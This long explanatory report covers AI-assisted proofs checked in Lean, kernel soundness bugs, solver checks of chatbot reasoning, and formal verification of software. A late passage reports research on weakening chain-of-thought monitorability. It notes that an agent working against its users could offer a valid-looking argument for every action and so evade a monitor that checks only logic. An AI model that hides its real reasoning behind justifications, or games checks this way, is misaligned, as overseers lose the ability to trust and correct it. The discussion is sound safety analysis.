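Two other results of that autumn were checked both by computer and by human experts. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The second result is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain questions. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted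 Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood it.

### What "checked in Lean" means

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error. These retractions do not show that the papers with Lean code are right.

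Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, examined this inference in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He puts the share of papers with Lean code at around 45%, but he also gives the number of theorems with code as 290, which would be 40% of 722. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were complete.

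Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-written one. The table gives the answers for the Riemann proof, taken from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after Alpöge's release.

| Question | What could go wrong | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the intended theorem? | A definition or condition is wrong | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
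| Does the code compile? | Lean reports an error | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves something else under the same name | Two programs confirmed that the statements were the same |
| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can compile without being true. Requiring a, b and c to be positive repairs it.

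This mistake is fairly harmless, since the false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, someone might write that for all positive a, b and c there is some n ≥ 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is true and takes a few lines to prove. If c ≤ a or c ≤ b, then aⁿ + bⁿ > cⁿ for every n. If c is larger than both, (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so it can equal 1 for at most one n. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified Wiles's theorem.

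AI systems often make mistakes when they translate mathematical statements into formal languages such as Lean. On a benchmark of 143 problems from theoretical computer science, nearly all of Turing Agent's Lean statements compiled, but only about 57–62% kept the original meaning. People can usually spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

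He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose, since one that covered every finite group would make the theorem true but worthless.

The second question can be hard to answer in practice. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because an AI-written program could in theory delete his files.

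Even good answers to all four questions support only the theorem, not a written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean had therefore checked the theorem, but not the argument that the user supplied.

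The same thing happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is proved differently and needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written lemma is false, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof and has to check the written one.

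They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question became pressing in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file, which he produced with AI assistance, appeared to refute the conjecture by exploiting one of the two kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed that month.

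Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types of object, and some types take parameters. For example, "list of numbers" has the parameter "number". To handle certain nested definitions, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type and checks that instead. If a parameter wasn't used to build a type's elements, it was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. The parameter could then contain a nonsensical expression, which a program could use to derive a proof of False. Lean's developers wrote a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

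Kumar's file also got past a week-old copy of nanoda. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checking. He knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He thought storing huge proofs so that other programs can check them was a constant burden, and that those programs could fail too.

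De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed different bugs in two programs. Nanoda's bug had been fixed before the disproof appeared, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda should have rejected it. Paulson's observation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if kernel bugs are rare and few people have tried to exploit them, we would expect even good checkers to catch little.

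In October, De Moura (2026) announced a stronger remedy in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

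Using Lean's official kernel to check the proof about con-leche adds protection, although it looks circular, because a false theorem would now have to pass both kernels. That could happen only if con-leche had a mistake of its own and the official kernel missed it when checking con-leche's proof. Errors in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program are a separate danger. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure.

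Nobody has yet shown that AI systems exploit kernel bugs on their own initiative. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try it without being told to. Still, the precaution takes little effort compared with reading millions of lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two versions of Lean's kernel and all four extra kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

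### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Two years before these results, Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued that open mathematical questions would stay hard for AI. They started from three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty corresponds to the difficulty of deciding, for any given statement, whether it follows from the axioms.
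2. For most interesting sets of axioms, no algorithm can decide this, or every algorithm takes impractically long on some statements.
3. A problem of that kind stays difficult whatever computers we build.

Logicians have proved the second premise. An algorithm can always determine whether a statement about whole numbers is true if the statement involves only addition. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in the 1970s that some short statements would take it impossibly long. If multiplication is also allowed, no algorithm can decide every statement.

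The number of provable statements also grows very fast. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine starting with a few statements and joining every pair with "and", then doing the same to the results. Ten statements become about 100, then 10,000, and after five rounds there are about 10³², nearly all of them worthless.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* (2025), Dean and Naibo also explained why the successes of the time didn't count against their argument. Machines had mostly succeeded by brute force, and with statements of the form "some number has property P". If such a statement is true, a computer can confirm it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an example. But checking numbers one at a time can never confirm that every number has a property. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of this second kind that automated methods had settled.

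The Riemann hypothesis is a question of exactly that form. It is equivalent to an inequality about the sum of a number's divisors, which must hold for every whole number n above 5,040:

sum of the divisors of n < e^γ × n × ln ln n

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,000 the divisors add up to 24,211, and the right-hand side is about 39,500. A computer could go on checking numbers forever without proving the hypothesis. Dean and Naibo's best-known examples of significant questions were also the Millennium Prize problems, which include both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

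Dean and Naibo had allowed that a machine might one day solve such a problem by something like brute force, but Alpöge and Claude's proof instead carries an idea from one area of mathematics into another, which is how Dean and Naibo said people had traditionally settled hard questions. A defender of their view could fairly reply that an expert guided Claude throughout the Riemann proof, but that doesn't explain OpenAI's October results. Most of those came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

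The argument fails at its first premise. The theorems about difficulty concern all statements, including countless ones that nobody would ask about. Mathematicians choose questions that connect with what they already know, and a system that has learned from their work can often guess which connections will help. Dean and Naibo saw this gap and thought that enough successes might make their argument obsolete. Their argument still shows that no system will settle every question, and that a run of successes doesn't guarantee the next one.

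### A proof that nobody understands

According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end two days after its release. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had argued a week earlier in Proofs and Prompts that a Lean certificate can't give a person knowledge. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks that to know a theorem, he has to study the proof and try to doubt it until he has convinced himself.

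By this standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they use, since few have studied every proof they cite. A formal check also differs from an expert's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it. Rubinstein has published the scripts and logs of his checks so that others can repeat them. If people can know things from reliable instruments, they now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

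They can also use that knowledge. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, which is now a theorem. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof to obtain the inequality about divisors, without needing to understand the 17 million lines.

They lack an explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Weatherall and Wolfson's point that mathematicians want more than correctness from a proof applies here, because an explanation might suggest how to solve other problems.

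People have begun to look for one, with help from AI. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. Its second version derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen simpler hypotheses. It proves none of them outright, but the Lean proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this kind of work to become more important. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and improving existing proofs.

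## Checking an AI's everyday reasoning step by step

A customer asking a shop's chatbot for a refund and the chatbot both write in English. Checking the chatbot's reasoning the way Lean checks a proof requires first translating it into formulas, and several recent systems use a language model to do this. A solver then tests whether each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. If a step fails, the system returns the failure to the model, which can repair its reasoning or request more information.

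### A refund request

Suppose a shop lets customers return an item for a refund within 30 days, unless they have opened it. Dana bought headphones 21 days ago and wants her money back. The chatbot drafts this reply: "You bought the headphones 21 days ago, which is within 30 days, so you can have a refund." In formulas, the argument is:

- Rule: days(x) ≤ 30 and not opened(x) → refund(x)
- Fact: days(headphones) = 21
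- Conclusion: refund(headphones)

To test the conclusion, the solver assumes that it is false and looks for a situation in which the rule, the fact and this assumption all hold. It finds one in which Dana bought the headphones 21 days ago, opened them and gets no refund, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The counterexample shows that the argument relies on an unstated premise, not opened(headphones). If we add that premise, the rule implies a refund and no counterexample remains. The chatbot therefore has a reason to ask Dana whether she has opened the headphones.

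Suppose she has. The chatbot then writes that she can't have a refund, and this conclusion fails the test too. The formula settles who gets a refund, but leaves open what happens to everyone else. The shop presumably meant that opened items don't qualify, which takes another formula:

opened(x) → not refund(x)

The word "unless" allows both readings, so someone has to choose between them.

A full check runs the solver twice, once with the conclusion and once with its denial. With both formulas in force, the two runs can give four combinations of results:

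| Premises about Dana's case | Is a refund possible? | Is a refusal possible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, nothing about opening | Yes | Yes | Neither follows |
| 21 days, unopened | Yes | No | A refund follows |
| 21 days, opened | No | Yes | A refusal follows |
| 21 days, opened and faulty, and a rule that faulty items always qualify | No | No | The premises contradict one another |

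The last case is dangerous because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. A system that tested only the denial would approve whatever the chatbot wrote.

### Checking finished answers

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, applied this method to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before its answer. Their system, VeriCoT, handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new symbols if the existing ones can't express it.
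2. Z3, a widely used solver, tests whether the formula contradicts what is already established or follows from it.
3. If it does neither, the language model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense.
4. Z3 tests whether the step follows once these premises are added. A language model can also judge whether the premises are acceptable.

One example in the VeriCoT paper concerns a child, Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies for a benefit. Nothing in the question links age to year of birth, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. It also finds the rule in the source document that the benefit covers children under 21 who live with a parent.

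Even the people who design these systems can misjudge what a formula implies. Feng and colleagues write that if the model had output "at most 15" instead, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But the added premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with Charlie being 12. To contradict the claim, VeriCoT would need a further premise, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Without it, VeriCoT could report only that the claim lacks support.

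The researchers tested VeriCoT on puzzles made of small sets of facts and rules, on biomedical questions that come with research abstracts, and on questions about tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from their overall accuracy figures.

| Questions | Chains of thought that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 61% |
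| Biomedicine | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer in the puzzles, where the premises are complete and exact, but very little evidence of one in biomedicine. The most common failure was a step for which VeriCoT could find no adequate premises. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and more of current models' reasoning would probably pass.

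Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks for questions much like Dana's. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a company uploads a document, such as its rules on employee benefits, and a language model extracts logical rules from it. A report links each rule to the passage it came from, so staff can correct mistakes before using the rules. The service then translates each chatbot answer into logic and tests it against the rules. It can report that an answer contradicts the rules or depends on an unstated assumption, as the first reply to Dana did. It doesn't block bad answers, so the company has to decide what to do with them.

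According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the service has "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) also gives a figure of up to 99%. Both figures are best cases. A checker must also reject incorrect answers, since one that approved everything would recognise every correct answer.

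### Models that learn to use a solver

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call Z3 while working on a problem. The model writes a set of formulas, runs Z3, reads the result or error message, and revises the formulas until it is ready to answer. To produce training examples, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempt each problem several times. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer and made real use of Z3. A second round of training taught the models to prefer such attempts to failed or poorly supported ones.

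The smallest model has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, its per-attempt accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The gain in consistency is more useful, because a customer usually asks a question only once. A model with 27 billion parameters had less room to improve, and rose from 99.1% to 99.5% per attempt. The models learned to use the Z3 solver better, but they had access to it both before and after training, so these figures don't measure how much the solver itself helps.

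One puzzle shows what the small model learned. Tom will rent a flat only if the deposit is below $1,500, and the deposit is at least $2,000. The model must decide whether he will rent it. Before training, it tested only whether Tom could decide against the flat, found that he could, and answered "uncertain". After training, it also tested whether he could rent it, found that he couldn't, and correctly answered "false".

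The 7,254 test problems came from 37 benchmarks, including logic puzzles, school arithmetic, law school admission tests, medical exams and trivia. Most offer a fixed set of answers, and Ganguly and colleagues say this is why even the untrained models usually got a problem right at least once in four attempts. On a separate test of five hard benchmarks, the trained 4-billion-parameter model got only 60% of attempts right and solved 44% of problems on all four attempts. All five benchmarks are also in the main set, where the model scored much higher on questions of these kinds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

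Some of the puzzles also reward habits that would be odd in daily life. In one, the premises imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The untrained model added the premises that rabbits and squirrels aren't turtles, and answered "false". The official answer is "uncertain", because the puzzle's premises don't rule out a rabbit or squirrel also being a turtle. The trained model tried similar premises but removed them after they led to a contradiction. This is useful in a logic exam, but in conversation people take it for granted that a rabbit isn't a turtle, which is why VeriCoT supplies common-sense premises.

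### What Lean checks

Lean has so far been used less for everyday arguments than for mathematics. In 2025 Joshua Leang and colleagues used the results of Lean's checks as feedback to train models on mathematical problems, but Feng and colleagues note that this approach relies on Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and so works only for mathematics.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system that applies Lean to business rules. A language model first translates each rule in a company's policy into a Lean program, and these programs then check an AI agent's work as the agent proceeds. One rule, from a customer service benchmark, requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original payment source.

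*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's workflow, the list of steps it is supposed to follow. A language model writes down what each step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks that earlier steps supply what each later step needs, assuming the AI model carries out every step correctly. In one faulty workflow for repairing software, the final step had to confirm a repair using details from an earlier step, but each step ran without any memory of the conversation, so those details would have been missing.

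Five AI models ran workflows that had passed this check and others that had failed it. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58% with the workflows that passed and 43% with those that failed. On 100 multiple-choice questions about AI research papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. The comparison used only three workflows of each kind per task, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The researchers also examined all 1,460 conditions that the language model had written for these workflows and found 36 mistakes, none of which changed a verdict.

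This kind of check can catch a badly organised plan before anyone runs it. But because the check assumes that the model does each step properly, it can't show that the agent's repair works or that the agent has understood a research paper correctly.

### What a solver cannot judge

If a translation turns "within 30 days" into "after 30 days", the solver will check the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which language models produced well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time in one family of logics, but it concludes that the best current methods only reduce errors of meaning and don't eliminate them. As with misstated theorems, no automatic check can rule out such errors in general, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge this as a basic limit of their own system.

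One response is to check the translation against the sentence's grammar. The system in *FOL-Proof* (2026) works out which readings the grammar allows, and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. Otherwise it reports that it found no match or that the check was inconclusive. This check could catch a reversed condition, but it can't determine which reading the writer intended. If a shop accepts returns of "sealed games and consoles", a formula that requires only the games to be sealed matches one legitimate reading, even if the shop meant that consoles must be sealed too.

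A better defence is that a company needs to translate its rules only once. People can then check the translation carefully, as experts did with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and thousands of decisions can rely on it. After that, only the facts of each case need translating. This defence is strong for shops, insurers and tax offices, but much weaker for a personal assistant that gets a different kind of question every few minutes.

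Vague words cause trouble even in the best possible translation. Suppose Dana cut the tape on the outer box but left the inner bag sealed. In the formula, opened(headphones) must be either true or false, but the shop's rule doesn't determine which. *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check for this reason, and AWS advises companies to upload documents with clear, unambiguous rules.

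The shop could define "opened" as having a broken inner seal, or have an employee decide and enter the decision as a fact. The solver can then check the rest. This works well when a rule contains only a few vague words and people mostly agree on how to apply them. But an exact definition can depart from the rule's purpose. If a company replaces "as soon as possible" with "within 24 hours", it can wait 23 hours to send a reply that it could have sent in five minutes and still comply.

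The premises may also be false, since Dana might be lying about the headphones. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service may mark this as valid if the school's rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

Defenders can reply that VeriCoT at least identifies the premises behind an answer, so users can concentrate on judging them. If some premises are merely probable, Adams's bound limits how uncertain the conclusion can be as a result. But people still have to judge the premises themselves or leave that to another language model. When Feng and colleagues had a model assess the common-sense premises that VeriCoT had supplied for tax questions, it rejected about one in six.

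Much of the advice people ask for has no natural deductive form. Suppose Dana asks whether she should take a job in another city. A system could make almost any answer pass a step-by-step check by adding a premise such as "anyone with Dana's savings and prospects should take the job", but that premise would be as doubtful as the advice.

Even this kind of advice has deductive parts. A solver can check whether Dana's notice period ends before the new job starts, or whether the salary would cover the rent and the train fares. Errors in such details can be expensive, so the checks are worth having, but they rarely show whether the advice is good. VeriCoT passed only 15% of chains of thought about tax law, which consists largely of written rules. Newer models should do better on tax, but a career decision involves far fewer written rules for a solver to apply.

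### The written argument and the thinking behind it

A valid argument from true premises may not be how the model reached its answer. Suppose the shop's chatbot tends to favour customers who sound angry. When one of them asks for a refund, it looks for an argument from the 30-day rule, and the solver approves the argument. If the premises are true, the customer is entitled to the refund whatever led the chatbot to grant it. But the shop has a serious problem if the chatbot sends calmer customers a vague reply without looking for an argument. Checking the refunds it grants would not reveal this, because they would all pass.

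The experiments suggest that a model's arguments can improve without its answers becoming much more accurate. When Feng and colleagues let the model revise chains of thought that had failed, the share that passed rose from 45% to 60% on the logic puzzles and from 15% to 25% on tax law. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles and rising from 80.0% to 81.4% on tax law. The feedback had mostly taught the model to justify its answers better. Training had a similar effect on a smaller model. Examples that had passed the check improved its accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, but a further round that rewarded passing raised the pass rate by about four points and hardly changed accuracy.

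Ganguly and colleagues found that a model can also call a solver without depending on it. Their untrained 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly in about 86% of attempts, but only about 77% were both correct and backed by a meaningful solver result. To count as meaningful, a result had to come from formulas that mentioned at least a quarter of the significant words in the problem, which is a lenient standard. In the remaining correct attempts, the model apparently found the answer some other way or guessed it.

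Until recently, people who read a model's chain of thought had some reason to think that it was part of how the model reached its answer, because models did badly on hard problems unless they wrote out intermediate steps. This reason is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published its latest results on how well people can monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

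One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematical problem a model can solve without writing out its steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training and some changes to architecture improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Other parts of training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

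A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may write either an accurate account of how it did so or a valid argument that played no part in reaching the answer. The logic solver can't distinguish the two, because it checks only whether the formulas follow from one another.

This is harmless for many purposes, as it is when Lean checks a proof. A shop can refund Dana after checking that the argument is valid and looking at the box. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about agents that work for long periods with little supervision, and it describes using other AI systems to review their actions and written reasoning for signs of harm. An agent working against its users could give a valid argument for every action, so a monitor that checked only the logic would miss it.

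## Specifications, and what verified software guarantees

People often can't tell why an AI agent did something, but when an agent writes a program, they can examine the program. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of a property it should have, for every input that the proof's assumptions allow. Experts used to need years to write such a proof for a sizable program, so they verified very few programs. AI systems now write these proofs in weeks, and most of the remaining difficulty is in the specifications.

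### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and we write this specification:

for every list L, the numbers in sort(L) are in order, smallest first

If a specification requires only that sort(L) be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification must also require each number to appear in sort(L) exactly as often as in L. Requiring only that the two lists contain the same numbers would allow a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, each list has only one right output, so a proof that the program meets them rules out every wrong answer. It doesn't rule out a program that runs forever, unless the specification also requires the program to finish.

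A proof's trusted base includes both the specification and the model of the machine. Many sorting and searching programs find the middle of a stretch of a list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. This works for ordinary whole numbers, but one common type of computer number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Java's standard library contained this mistake for about nine years before Joshua Bloch described it in 2006. A proof that treats computer numbers as ordinary whole numbers would not reveal this mistake.

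### The case against program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal proofs of programs, "no matter how obtained", would never matter to software as much as proofs matter to mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Nobody would do that for a program's proof, which would be enormously long and dull. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing. A small change can alter a program's behaviour completely, so a proof about last month's version may be useless for the current one. In a 1977 version of the paper, they had predicted that verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

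Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought it made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered readers a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and its most naive supporters.

Researchers later verified some substantial programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates one of them, CompCert, to 2005. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved in Rocq that it translates each construct of the C language correctly, then combined these results into a theorem about whole programs. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

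The other famous example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Writing the kernel itself took about two person-years. The first proof relied on the compiler to translate the C correctly, but *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) reports extending the proof to the machine code for one kind of processor. These projects showed that people could verify real software, but few companies could pay for ten times as much work on the proof as on the program.

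### Where the bugs were

Researchers have since searched hard for bugs in verified software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed random programs to a range of C compilers, including CompCert, and found that all the others produced wrong code without warning. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found only a few errors, all in code that the proof didn't yet cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that each run on several computers. Most were in unverified code that connected the systems' protocols to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. They found none in the protocols themselves, which the developers had proved correct.

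AI has made searches for bugs in verified software more thorough. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a search, done with Claude's help, that ran a program verified in Lean 105 million times. The application code made no memory errors in those runs. The search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need.

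Testing and proof therefore work well together. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it on about 64 million deliberately altered proof files, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. They point out that such tests can't add anything to a proof, but do test the assumptions the proof depends on. One of these assumptions in Keel is that compiled C code behaves as the developers' model of C predicts.

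People can also describe a theorem too broadly. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the project had proved only some strong security properties of certain parts of the system.

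### No crashes in 239 tests

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

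Nobody wrote new specifications for this. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that call a library's functions with random data to see whether anything crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned the tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines a library and its test into one machine-code program, with extra checks that make the program crash if it uses memory it shouldn't.
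2. Software adds mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

The theorem covers every input up to the limit, while a fuzz test can try only some of them. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way, including some that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and total about 180 million lines. Lim and colleagues say people essentially don't need to read the proofs. People do have to trust Rocq, the models of the processor and operating system, and the tests themselves.

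The models don't match most people's computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program, but the theorem assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine and allows the program to crash while starting up.

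A more serious limitation comes from using tests as specifications. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small library that lets a program open some data, read it in pieces and close it. Each read should return at most the number of bytes that remain, but the library mistakenly uses the total length of the data as the limit. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. On the first read all the data remains, so the two limits are equal, and Claude could prove that the test never crashes, despite the bug.

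Suppose another program opens 64 bytes of data, reads 40, then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but the library copies 40, taking the last 16 from memory beyond the end of the data. Attackers exploit such errors to steal passwords and keys. The proof is correct, but it covers only programs that read once.

Anthropic and Theorem have released the proofs for 32 of the libraries. In 29 of these, the tests mention an average of 22% of a library's functions. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure is only 6.5%. Lim and colleagues, who made these counts, propose replacing each fuzz test with one in which the input data determines which functions to call, in any order the library's rules allow. The small library's rules forbid reading before opening or after closing. A theorem about this test would cover every program that follows the rules, and the faulty library would fail the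 test.

They had AI agents write such tests, which mention 89% of the functions on average, and reviewed them by hand. But they haven't yet proved the theorems, which are harder because a prover can no longer follow one fixed series of calls. It has to find a fact that stays true however many calls a program makes, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the data.

Even a proof for every possible caller would establish only that the library doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website may let one customer see another's orders without ever crashing. Some of the tests check more than crashes, such as whether compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original,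 and the proof then covers that too.

### Signal's secrets

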